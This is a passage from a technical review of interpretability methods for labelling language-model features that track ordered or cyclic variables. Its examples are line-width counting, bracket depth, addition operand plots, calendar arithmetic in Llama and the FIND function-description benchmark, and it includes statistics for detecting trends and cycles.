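Some newer explainers work directly from a model's internal states instead of the passages. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's state vectors as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. In the main tests, the trained models had to report hidden information, such as a secret word or the subject of a model's fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether this kind of explainer can identify an order or a cycle.

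The nearest result is in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). A natural language autoencoder pairs a model that describes an internal state in English with one that tries to rebuild the state from the description. Bazzani and Mossing used these descriptions to sort book excerpts written between 1700 and 1920 into three periods, and blog posts into three groups by the author's age. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B named the right group more often from descriptions of its own states than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contain some information about an ordered variable. But the scoring treats the groups as unordered, so assigning a book from 1710 to the latest period counts as the same error as assigning it to the middle one.

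A description of one state can give at most one position, such as "prose from around 1850". But activation oracles accept more than one vector at a time, so a simple first test would be to supply the states for January, June and December and ask which two are closest.

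## Counting tasks: sweeps over ordered inputs

Character counts, bracket depths and table rows are convenient to study because a program can compute the correct value for every token, so anyone can plot a feature's activation against that value. In the most detailed study of this kind, researchers saw an order in the plots that they had missed when reading the passages that activate the features.

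### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the line already has, how wide the document's lines are, and how long the next word is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, another of Anthropic's commercial models, does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

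Their features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. The first clue came from a diagram of which features influence which others on a single prompt. Two features were active at the word "called". One seemed to fire when the line was 35 to 55 characters long, and the other when it was 45 to 65. The researchers then computed the mean activation of every feature at each character count and found ten with smooth curves that varied strongly with the count. Each covers its own range, but the ranges overlap, so two features are active at most counts. The ranges also widen as the line gets longer.

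The ten features tile a curve of 150 positions and reconstruct it closely. Dictionaries of other sizes produced very similar ranges, so the tiling is probably not an accident of one training run. The model also uses this information. At a point 42 characters into a line, the researchers replaced the average state for that count with the average state for other counts. Changing only six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line.

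### Why passages don't show the count

Before making the plots, Gurnee and colleagues had seen dozens of features that were vaguely about newlines and line-broken text. The differences between them "were not obvious from flipping through the activating examples" and became clear only with synthetic text. The researchers at least knew that the model was breaking lines, information an automated explainer might not have.

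Almost any word can occur 45 characters into a line, so the active tokens have little in common. But the passages all come from wrapped text, so an explainer would most likely label the feature "wrapped text". To find the character count, it would have to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break.

As with bracket depth, Delphi's 32-token passages may be too short. At an average of 4.5 characters per token, a passage with the active token in the middle includes about 72 characters before it, so for a feature that responds to counts around 100, the passage would usually omit the start of the line. Longer passages would fix this, but the explainer would still have to add up the characters. Printing "character 47 of the line" beside the token would solve both problems, but someone would have to think of counting characters first.

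Another family of features fires on the line break itself, depending on how much room was left in the line. These features help the model predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit. The active token in these examples is always a line break, and the differences appear only when you compare the line's length with that of earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it would be tempting to dismiss these features as "newline" features.

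### Four variables in open models

Bassi and Tomar looked for similar tiling in four variables: bracket depth, the indentation of Python code (0 to 5 steps of four spaces), position in a table, and the size of numbers in web text. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, but the feature results cover only the two Gemma models because no ready-made SAEs existed for Qwen3-4B.

At each of four layers, they took the features active on more than 5% of tokens, ranked them by how much their tuning curves varied between values, and examined the top 20. A feature counts as selective if its peak is more than three times its mean, and as monotonic if its curve almost never falls or almost never rises. The table gives the number out of 20 at the layer with the most selective features.

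| Variable | Gemma-2-2B, selective | Gemma-2-2B, monotonic | Gemma-2-9B, selective | Gemma-2-9B, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Size of number | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Neither count cleanly measures order. Selectivity depends on the heights in a curve but not on which value has which height, so shuffling the depths would leave all 15 selective bracket features selective.

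The criterion also excludes broad peaks. If the mean is taken over the eleven depths, a feature that drops from its peak to zero in three equal steps on each side has a peak 3.7 times its mean and passes. If the drop takes four steps, the ratio is 2.75 and the feature fails. The criterion is stricter with six indentation levels. A feature that peaks at a middle level and reaches half its maximum at the levels on either side has a ratio of at most 3, so it fails. This may partly explain why fewer indentation features are selective.

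The monotonic count comes closer to measuring order, but it could include a feature that fires only at depth 0. That feature's activation never rises, but it doesn't change gradually.

Of the two features described earlier, the sharp depth-0 detector is feature 9213 and the steadily rising one is feature 302, both at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B. A third feature in that layer, 13542, peaks at the maximum depth. Feature 9213 also ranks among the top 20 for other variables, again mainly because it fires at the value 0. Bassi and Tomar therefore think "beginning of structure" describes it better than a position in an ordering. A bracket sweep alone would have led to the label "outermost bracket level", which is too narrow.

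### Public labels for bracket features

On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labeled feature 13542 "the beginning of a document or text". If this is the feature that peaks at maximum bracket depth, the label omits both the brackets and their depth.

The match is probable but not certain. The public SAEs for Gemma come in versions that differ in how many features fire at once, and Bassi and Tomar don't say which they used. Neuronpedia lists feature 13542 as active on 0.029% of tokens in general text. To pass the 5% filter, the feature must have been active at least 170 times as often in the bracket data. Text full of brackets could explain that gap, but so could a different SAE. The identity of feature 6631, which Bassi and Tomar list as another detector of the value 0, is also in doubt. Neuronpedia labels the layer 8 feature with that number as being about brainstorming ideas, but Bassi and Tomar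 may have meant a different layer.

The label for 13542 is not distinctive, whichever feature it belongs to. Neuronpedia labels feature 8115 in the same dictionary "the beginning of a document or section", and its label for feature 8250 adds only that the feature looks for the start token.

Other labels do mention brackets. Neuronpedia shows labels from three explainers for feature 2893 at layer 16: "nested parentheses and brackets in mathematical or programming expressions", "Nested parenthesis", and "mathematical expressions and code". It labels a layer 7 feature "nested parentheses and brackets", and its label for a layer 8 feature begins with "closing parentheses". "Nested" implies a depth of at least two, but none of these labels would help a reader tell depth 3 from depth 8. Without tuning curves for these features, nobody can say whether the labels miss a dependence on depth or the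 features have none.

### How far to trust the bracket curves

The evidence for bracket depth is weaker than the 15 selective features suggest. Bassi and Tomar trained a probe to read the depth from the model's internal state. In Gemma-2-2B, it was right on at least 99% of the tokens it had trained on but only 54% of new ones, still well above the 9% expected from guessing. They suspect the probe learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth.

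The same shortcut could affect a tuning curve, since the curve averages over the tokens that occur at each depth. Half of the bracket sequences were synthetic and half came from real code. If the deepest nesting is mostly in the synthetic half, a feature that responds to long runs of bare brackets would appear to rise with depth. This might explain a curve like that of feature 302, but no one has shown that it does.

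At layer 8, the average internal states for bracket depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and the average for depth 0 is far from them. Bassi and Tomar classify brackets as a one-dimensional manifold because, from the middle layers on, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance between the averages. But one distant point and a tight group always lie roughly along a line, so this figure is not evidence that depths 2 to 10 are in order.

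### Sweeps along the wrong variable

Bassi and Tomar grouped numbers by order of magnitude (1 to 9, 10 to 99, and so on). The tuning curves were erratic, and no feature in the top 20 was monotonic at any layer they tested in either model. They concluded that the SAEs cannot break numeric magnitude into an orderly family of features. Some of these features may instead be orderly along a different variable.

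A feature that depends only on the last digit would look disordered in this sweep. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on numbers ending in 0 and 0 on all others. If 30% of two-digit numbers in the corpus end in 0, as do 45% of three-digit numbers, 15% of four-digit numbers (many of which are years) and 60% of five-digit numbers, the average activations for one- to five-digit numbers are 0, 3, 4.5, 1.5 and 6. The feature's activation repeats every ten numbers, but its curve in the sweep rises, falls and rises again because it reflects how often people write round numbers.

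The sweep would hide a year feature in a different way. It puts all years from 1000 to 9999 into one group, so a gradual peak around 1975 becomes a single spike at four-digit numbers, and the feature would count as selective but not monotonic. A mixture of features for years, ages and prices could therefore produce something like the 12 selective and 0 monotonic features in the table. This is an inference from how the sweep works, and plotting the same activations against the last digit or the year would test it.

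Wrapped text poses the same problem. Suppose a feature fires when ten characters remain before the line's limit. If every line is 50 characters wide, its activation peaks at 40, and the obvious label is "40 characters into the line". At a width of 80, the feature fires at 70. Only a sweep that also varies the width can distinguish the two descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that all respond between about 20 and 45 characters. One fires at every line width, one responds most strongly on wide lines, and one responds most strongly close to the limit. They would look like near-duplicates if plotted against character count alone.

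The researchers had made this mistake themselves. At first they trained probes without looking at features, and they probed for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They also didn't expect the model to represent line width only at line breaks. A sweep that reads activations at any other token would miss it.

The model's average states follow a curve that twists through about six dimensions, yet a straight-line readout predicted the character count with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.985. A very good straight-line fit therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

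One easy safeguard is to label every token with all the plausible variables and plot the same activations against each. For wrapped text, these include the character count, token count, line width and characters remaining. Testing a feature that depends on two of them jointly requires a sweep over both.

### A procedure for sweeps

The procedure below is original, although parts of it follow the studies above.

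1. Choose an ordered variable and list others that tend to change with it.
2. Write several carrier sentences, which are fixed sentences with a gap for the value, and put every value into every sentence.
3. Record the activation at the value's own token and at a later token, then average over the sentences to get a tuning curve.
4. Calculate a rank correlation to look for a steady rise or fall, and fit a cosine plus a sine to look for a cycle.
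5. Give the explainer the results in random order.
6. Check the description on new sentences.

Carrier sentences address the weakness of the bracket data by putting every value in the same surroundings. Several are necessary because a feature may respond to one sentence for reasons unrelated to the value. For example, "The lake froze on Monday" could activate a winter feature whatever the day.

The random order matters for two reasons. If all the values go into one long prompt in sequence, the tenth value always comes tenth, and a feature that tracks position in the text will seem to track the value. It is safer to run each sentence separately. An explainer that receives a list from January to December may also write "rises through the year" because of the order of the list, not the activations. As a control, a researcher can reassign the activations to the months at random and ask again,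 and if the explainer still reports a trend, it is not basing that trend on the activations.

The rank correlation compares each value's place in the ordering with its place when the values are sorted by activation. If *d<sub>v</sub>* is the difference between the two places for value *v*, and there are *n* values and no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_v d_v^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. Bassi and Tomar used its absolute value to check whether attention heads that rearrange the average states keep them in order. In Qwen3-4B it was at least 0.77 for indentation and at most 0.23 for numbers, although the heads rearranged both strongly. A peak in the middle of the range gives a correlation near 0, so the statistic would miss most of the ten character-count features. For those, one has to check whether the curve rises to a single peak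 and then falls.

For a cycle with period *T*, the fit is

$$f(v) \approx a + b\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T} + c\sin\frac{2\pi v}{T}$$

The period would be 7 for weekdays, 12 for months and 10 for last digits. The sine term is needed because a cosine alone can fit only a wave with a peak or trough at *v* = 0. The fitted wave rises √(*b*<sup>2</sup> + *c*<sup>2</sup>) above its mean, and the signs and ratio of *b* and *c* determine where it peaks.

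It is important to calculate both statistics, because a cycle can produce a strong rank correlation and a trend can produce a good cyclic fit. A pure yearly cosine wave that peaks in April has a rank correlation of −0.74 with the month number, which looks like a strong downward trend. If it peaks in January, the correlation is only −0.23. A steady rise from January to December is not cyclic, yet the cosine and sine account for 63% of its variance. Random noise over twelve months would exceed 49% only one time in twenty, so the rise would be mistaken for a cycle.

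The step from December back to January distinguishes a smooth cycle from a steady rise. In the cycle, it is no larger than the largest of the other steps, but in the steady rise it is eleven times as large as each of them. When the inputs are years, a longer sweep also distinguishes the two. The ten-year wave again accounts for 63% of the variance in a steady rise over one decade, but only 0.6% over a century.

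An explainer could also mistake small repeated bumps in a response for a cycle, although a line of text does not loop back to its start. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes, one for each character count. A typical probe's response falls on either side of its own count, then rises slightly again further away. They showed that this ripple appears naturally when many positions have to fit into few dimensions.

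### How often chance produces a hump

With few values, a random curve can look cyclic. Suppose a feature has a different activation on each of *n* values around a loop, and every ordering of the activations is equally likely. The curve has a single hump if activation falls at every step from its maximum to its minimum in both directions around the loop.

The highest activation can be at any of *n* places. Each of the remaining activations, apart from the lowest, can be on either side of the peak, which gives 2<sup>*n*−2</sup> choices. Once those are fixed, the falling order determines where everything goes. There are *n*! orderings in total, so the probability of a single hump is

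$$P = \frac{n \cdot 2^{\,n-2}}{n!}$$

If responses are random, the probability of a single peak around the cycle is 4.4% for seven weekdays (224 of 5,040 orderings) and 0.003% for twelve months. Among 200 features with random responses, about nine would show a false weekly peak, but a false yearly peak would almost never appear. For *n* inputs on a line, the probability of a single peak, including one at either end, is 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*!, which is also 4.4% for the six indentation levels.

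The formula assumes that no activations are equal, but in sparse features many are exactly zero. If a feature fires on only two days of the week, they are adjacent a third of the time by chance. A feature that fires on only one day always has a single hump, so the hump is not evidence of order.

New carrier sentences are of limited help with this problem, because a feature may respond to the seven day names in a fixed pattern that happens to form a hump, and the same pattern would then appear in every new sentence. Different words for the same values, such as "Mon" and "Tue" or the Spanish names, are a better test. If the accidental patterns in two sets of words were independent, a random feature would show a hump in both about 0.2% of the time. Requiring the peak to fall on the same day in both sets makes the test stricter.

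New sentences are more useful for finding where a description fails. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@" into a prompt without changing the length of its lines. In files that record changes to code, this string can mark where the line count should restart. Some of the attention heads that count characters attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the next line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried left the line break as the top prediction. Those that strongly disrupted it were mostly related to code or were separators. The experiment did not measure the ten count features directly, but the description "characters since the last line break", which fits the prose sweep well, may be wrong for some text that contains code.

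## Addition: two-number sweeps that reveal repeating patterns

A sweep over one variable can miss a feature that depends on two. Suppose a feature fires when a model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A sweep over the first number shows spikes at 6, 16, 26 and so on if every test prompt adds 59, but stays flat if every prompt adds 50. Addition is good for studying such features because a program can test every pair of numbers in a chosen range.

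### How to read an operand plot

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" through Claude 3.5 Haiku, with *a* and *b* each going from 0 to 99. They recorded every feature's activation on the equals sign. An operand plot shows one feature's activations on a square grid, with *a* along one axis, *b* along the other, and each cell coloured by activation. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the layers in which a model processes each token separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion methods paper, credits the idea of operand plots to Nikankin and colleagues, who had plotted single neurons this way.

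The table lists the main patterns. The cell counts are original arithmetic and assume that each feature follows its rule exactly.

| Pattern in the grid | What the feature responds to | Active cells, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One diagonal band | A sum near some value, for example 88 to 96 | 837 |
| Parallel stripes ten apart | One number ending in 9, whatever the other is | 1,000 |
| Diagonal lines ten apart | A sum ending in 5 | 1,000 |
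| Lattice of points ten apart | One number ending in 6 and the other in 9 | 200 |

Ameisen and colleagues point out that the plot describes the feature completely on these prompts, since it contains every activation. A label only needs to express the pattern in words.

The patterns also combine into a method of adding. For 36 + 59, one group of features gives a rough sum of 92, and another gives the last digit, 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The rough sum can be off by as much as 4 in either direction and the method will still give the right answer.

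A pattern can even show how far the calculation has got. Suppose each number makes its own contribution to a feature, so that the feature's input is *h*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*), and the feature fires when *h* is positive. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and fires when the total passes a threshold. If it fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions are involved. Those pairs sum to 4 and 6, so the feature can't fire only on the diagonal where the sum is 5. The model needs an intermediate step to produce that diagonal, and Ameisen and colleagues found that the lattice features provide it.

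### The feature for 6 and 9

The lattice feature that takes part in 36 + 59 has an obvious label for anyone who has the grid: "adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9". Its examples from ordinary text look very different. Lindsey and colleagues found these among them:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature fires where the end time of a measurement comes next. The period began at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the model predicts minute 45.
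- In a table of business costs, it fires in a column that rises by just under $9,000 a month, from $26,880 to $35,820.
- In a list of references, it fires on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 59 + 36 gives 95, so the model predicts 1995.

None of these passages contains an explicit addition problem. An explainer given them would probably write "numbers in tables and citations", although nobody seems to have tested this. Quantile sampling would not help, because the problem isn't a shortage of weak activations. The number 1959 does not appear in the citation, so the explainer would have to calculate it from the volume and the year, and would need some cue to do so.

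The next number ends in 5 each time, or has 35 as its thousands, so a careful explainer might produce "before a number ending in 5". That is much closer, but it also covers 2 + 3 and 7 + 8. It predicts 1,000 active cells on the grid, of which 800 would be wrong.

The label from the grid is incomplete too, because it doesn't show that the feature also helps to date journal articles. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. A good label needs both kinds of evidence, as in "adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, including in sums that the text only implies, such as publication years".

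Some interventions gave less clear results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. They advise interpreting such number patterns with caution.

Asking the model how it adds can't replace the grid. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15. But its features on that prompt were the same as before, and they computed an estimate and the last digit in parallel. An explainer that relied on its own idea of how addition works could easily make the same mistake.

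Two descriptions can fit even a complete grid equally well. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found respond to, for example, a range of values, a remainder or a pattern of digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some of these are different names for the same thing. A neuron that responds to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be sensitive to the units digit. Every number with that remainder ends in 4 or 9, so "remainder 4 when divided by 5" and "ends in 4 or 9" pick out exactly the same cells. Either description of the activation is adequate, because a reader could redraw the grid from it.

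### Remainder circles in Llama 3.1 8B

The same repeating patterns turn up in tasks that don't look like arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues studied one layer of Llama closely and found that the model answers month questions by ordinary addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains their study in plainer terms. Llama represents a number as a position on several circles, and each circle tracks the remainder after division by a different number. The number 17 sits at 1 on the circle for 2, at 2 on the circle for 5, at 7 on the circle for 10 and at 17 on the circle for 100. To add 6 and 8, the model adds the remainders separately on each circle. It gets 0 on the circle for 2 and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10, which are the remainders for 14.

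The circle for 100 could in principle distinguish all the numbers below 100 on its own. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle for 10 and 180° on the circle for 2. The circles for 2 and 10 probably help the model separate neighbouring numbers. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just two neurons that track odd and even sums, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

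To find the circles, they trained probes on the internal states for sums, for every period *T* from 1 to 150. Each pair of probes had to predict

$$\sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}$$

The probes worked reliably only for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100. Without further training, the same probes also recovered circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 from questions about weekdays, months and hours, whose own cycles have periods 7, 12 and 24.

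At this stage, 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, carry out most of the computation. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%.

The grids for these neurons are much like operand plots, with the starting month, day or hour in the rows and the number to add in the columns. Neuron 8409 responds to seven hours after 06:00 and to seven months after June. It responds again to seventeen hours after 16:00, where both numbers are ten higher. Each neuron in this model multiplies two signals. For questions about hours, one of neuron 8887's signals is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other is strong when the number to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each signal alone makes stripes on the grid, but their product is large only where the stripes cross, which makes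 a lattice. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs like this on the calendar and clock tasks.

### Why "calendar cycle" would be the wrong label

An explainer that saw one of these neurons fire on month questions could reasonably suspect a yearly cycle, but that could be wrong. Suppose a feature fires whenever the month's number plus the number of months to add ends in 4. The questions in the study add between 1 and 24 months, so the possible totals are 4, 14, 24 and 34, and the answers are April, February, December and October. An explainer that saw only the answers might describe the feature as "even-numbered months", even though it never fires when the answer is June or August. Plotting the same activations against the total would show spikes ten apart.

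A sweep through the twelve months alone would be misleading. For example, if a wave repeats every ten months and peaks in October, a fitted wave with a period of twelve months accounts for 88% of its variance from January to December (an original calculation, using the cosine and sine fit described for counting tasks). Most people would accept that as a yearly cycle. The two waves can be distinguished only over a longer range, where the ten-month wave peaks at totals of 10, 20 and 30, and the twelve-month wave at 10, 22 and 34.

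Feucht and colleagues tested the difference directly in Llama by taking the part of the internal state that carries the result in one prompt and copying it into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month.

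Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, yet they gave different numbers after the transfer. If the feature held only a position in the calendar, the two numbers would have been the same.

The model's mistakes also suggest that it adds the numbers first and then converts the total to a month. It got every month question right when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% right when the total was higher and had to be converted. If the model were moving around a ring of months, going from December to January should be no harder than any other step.

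Steering with the circles is weaker evidence than the transfer experiments, which didn't require enlarging the circles. Setting the circles to a new total shifted the answers in all the tasks, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the resulting account compelling but incomplete for this reason.

The ring of months still exists at the month's own token throughout the model, and a ring for the answer appears at the last token around layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The label "position in the calendar" could be accurate for these rings but wrong for the neurons in layer 18. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. The model may use a different mechanism for a question like "what month is four months before July?"

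### Language models as readers of addition features

People did nearly all of this reading. Ameisen and colleagues assigned their labels by hand and said they generally found human labels more reliable than those from their automated pipeline. In the Llama study, a calculation matched each neuron to a period, but people had already chosen to look for circles.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an automated attempt. It ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 two-digit sums and sorted the neurons involved into 256 clusters. One explainer model received prompts with marks on the tokens that contributed most to a cluster's activation, and another received scores for how much the cluster raised or lowered each candidate answer. Neither explainer received operand plots. A third model, Claude Opus 4.6, condensed their descriptions into a short label.

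Some of the labels describe order or repetition. Of the 57 that the researchers list for the sum 18 + 24, eleven refer to sums near a particular value, such as "sums near 42". Four clearly describe a repeating condition: two refer to even numbers, one to a first number ending in 4, and one to a ones digit of 5. Others, such as "correct diverse addition", give very little information.

The researchers also drew a grid for each cluster, against which a few labels can be checked. The cluster "sums near 42" is active when the sum is about 40 or about 140. Its label leaves out the repeat every hundred, so it misses the larger part of the pattern, since 41 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 add up to 40 and 59 pairs add up to 140. (The longer descriptions behind the label may have included the repeat.) The label "correct even operand sums" belongs to a cluster that is active whenever the sum is even.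 Read literally, the label would exclude sums of two odd numbers, which are half of the cases.

Interventions offer a second check. When Arora and colleagues switched off or doubled any single cluster, the top answer to 18 + 24 stayed the same, but switching some clusters off made other answers more likely. Without the "correct even operand sums" cluster, the odd neighbours 41 and 43 rose to 2.8% and 1.5%, as one would expect if the cluster favours even sums. Without a different cluster labelled "correct even sums", the even numbers 40 and 44 gained instead, so that label looks doubtful, or at least incomplete.

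Labels from ordinary text seem to do worse. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini five passages for each feature of Gemma-2-2B, along with the tokens the feature promotes, and had it sort the features into named groups. Across 15 prompts, two of them sums, a judge model picked the right member of a group from ten candidates 93% of the time, compared with 67% for groups made by people. But on arithmetic, the researchers found the labels too coarse to capture the structure already known to be there.

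The contrast with Arora and colleagues suggests that explainers need a sweep before they can report a repeating pattern, but it doesn't prove this, because the two projects used different models, units and explainers. A cleaner test would use the same explainer to label each of one model's lattice features twice, once from ordinary passages and once from the 10,000 sums.

### Where a grid is possible

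An operand plot requires a list of every possible input, and such lists are rare outside arithmetic and the calendar. Testing Llama on month questions took 288 prompts, and weekday questions took 98. Covering every pair of numbers below 100 takes 10,000 prompts, and adding a third number raises that to a million. Sampling could reduce the number of prompts, but a sparse sample may miss a lattice that covers only 2% of the cells.

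A bigger obstacle than cost is that the plot covers only the prompts in its grid. The 10,000 sums don't show how the feature for 6 and 9 behaves in citations, where it also fires. Someone could build a grid for citations too, with volume numbers along one side and founding years along the other, but only after discovering that a journal's founding year matters.

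## Functions with known answers: can a model recognise a curve it samples?

Outside arithmetic and the calendar, an explainer usually has to choose which inputs to try. If its description is then poor, the cause is hard to find, because nobody knows for certain the right description of a real feature. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing their own functions and testing models on those.

Early tests of this kind were small. Bills and colleagues, for example, used 19 invented neurons. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced more than 2,000 functions, each inside a program that a model could run but not read. A thousand take numbers and include straight lines, steps and sine waves. Another thousand change strings of letters, and 275 imitate parts of a language model, for example by returning how closely a word relates to a hidden concept.

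### An agent and a hidden function

The model works as an explainer agent, which means that it writes its own inputs, sees the outputs and revises its description. For numeric functions it could try any values from −128 to 128, as often as it liked. It then had to describe the function in words and write code that imitates it. If *f* is the true function and *g* is the agent's code, the score is the normalised mean squared error over that range:

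$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{E[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{E[f(x)^2]}$$

The code passes if this is below 0.1. For concepts, a judge model reads the agent's description and picks which of three words fits it, so guessing scores about 0.33.

| Model | Numeric functions, own inputs | Concepts, own inputs | Concepts, ten examples only | Concepts, examples and then own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
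| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

GPT-4's 33% covers numeric functions of every shape, including some with added noise or a corrupted interval. The published breakdown is by complexity, so it doesn't show how many of the sine waves GPT-4 recovered. The models tested are also from 2023. Newer ones write much better code and would probably score higher, but nobody seems to have published their results on the numeric functions.

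GPT-4's score on concepts rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it started with ten example words, two of them related to the concept. The examples account for the whole gain, since GPT-4 scored the same with them when it ran no tests of its own. Without them, it tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a narrow concept like spiders.

The concept functions return graded values, much like features. For road transport, one function returned 0.98 for "car", 0.54 for "scooter", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.13 for "train". GPT-4 described it as selective for ground transportation vehicles and listed scooters alongside cars. That description is enough to pick the right word out of three, so this part of FIND, like detection scoring, doesn't test whether a description captures the grades. Only the numeric functions test whether an agent can describe a curve.

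### A drop in the wrong place

One numeric function stays at 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around 5.7 and stays at 0.7 for higher ones. GPT-4 tried five inputs, then six more, and then every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. GPT-4 still wrote that the drop lies between −6 and 0, although the first batch had returned 9.7 at 0.

The agent chose its inputs well but misread the results. Its code would still pass, with an error of about 0.04 (an original calculation), because the misplaced drop affects only about a dozen of the 257 whole numbers in the range. When labelling a feature, the same mistake would put the label's threshold in the wrong place.

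### Cycles that fall between the inputs

The six inputs in GPT-4's second batch were −110, −100, −50, 50, 100 and 110. They suited a function with a single drop, but they are all multiples of ten, so a function that repeats every ten units would return the same value for all six and look constant. In this run, the agent's earlier inputs of −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129 would have shown that it was not constant, because a sine wave of period 10 takes different values there.

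A sine wave of period 2 that crosses its middle value at 0 is easier to miss because it returns that value at every whole number. All three of GPT-4's batches would show a flat line, and only fractional inputs such as 0.5 would reveal the wave.

The general rule is that inputs at an even spacing *d* cannot identify a period shorter than 2*d*. A wave with a shorter period produces exactly the same outputs as some slower wave. For a true period *T* between 2*d*/3 and 2*d*, the slower wave's period *T*′ satisfies

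$$\frac{1}{T'} = \left|\frac{1}{T}-\frac{1}{d}\right|$$

If the function repeats every 12 units and the agent samples every 10, it will see a cycle of 60.

Sparse sampling can even make a cycle look like a trend. Suppose a feature's activation equals the last digit of the year, and an agent tries 1900, 1911, 1922 and so on up to 1999. The activations rise steadily from 0 to 9, so the agent would reasonably write "more strongly for later years". Trying 1909 would expose the mistake, because its activation is also 9.

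Years, weekdays and bracket depths change in whole steps, so an agent that samples consecutive values misses nothing between them. About twenty consecutive years would show a ten-year cycle twice, and a few widely spaced years would then show whether there is also a long trend. Temperature has no smallest step, so the agent would need to try some fractions of a degree before ruling out variation within a single degree.

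### What the pass mark rewards

Finding a cycle is not enough to pass in FIND, because the code has to stay in step with it across the whole range. Suppose a wave centred on zero has period *T*, and the agent's code has the right height and starts in step at *x* = 0 but has period *T*′. The error is then approximately

$$\mathrm{NMSE} \approx 2\left(1-\frac{\sin\delta}{\delta}\right), \qquad \delta = 2\pi \cdot 128\left|\frac{1}{T}-\frac{1}{T'}\right|$$

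For a true period of 10 and a fitted period of 10.1, δ is 0.80 and the error is 0.20, twice the maximum allowed. An agent that finds a true period of 10.1 and rounds it to 10 also fails, even though "repeats about every ten" would be a good description. To pass, the agent must estimate a period of 10 to within about 0.7%.

An offset has the opposite effect, because the denominator includes the function's average level. If a wave of amplitude *A* is centred on *B*, code that always returns *B* has an error of

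$$\frac{A^2/2}{A^2/2 + B^2}$$

This is below 0.1 whenever *B* is more than about 2.1 times *A*. FIND draws its scales and offsets at random from the integers between −30 and 30. If the draws are uniform and independent, an agent could get a passing score on about 22% of the sine waves without noticing that they are waves.

| True function | Agent's code | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave of period 10, centred on 0 | Period 10.05 | 0.05 | Pass |
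| Wave of period 10, centred on 0 | Period 10.1 | 0.20 | Fail |
| Wave of period 10, centred on 0 | Period 10.5 | 2.33 | Fail |
| Wave of period 10, centred on 0 | Always 0 | 1.00 | Fail |
| Wave of amplitude 5, centred on 20 | Always 20 | 0.03 | Pass |
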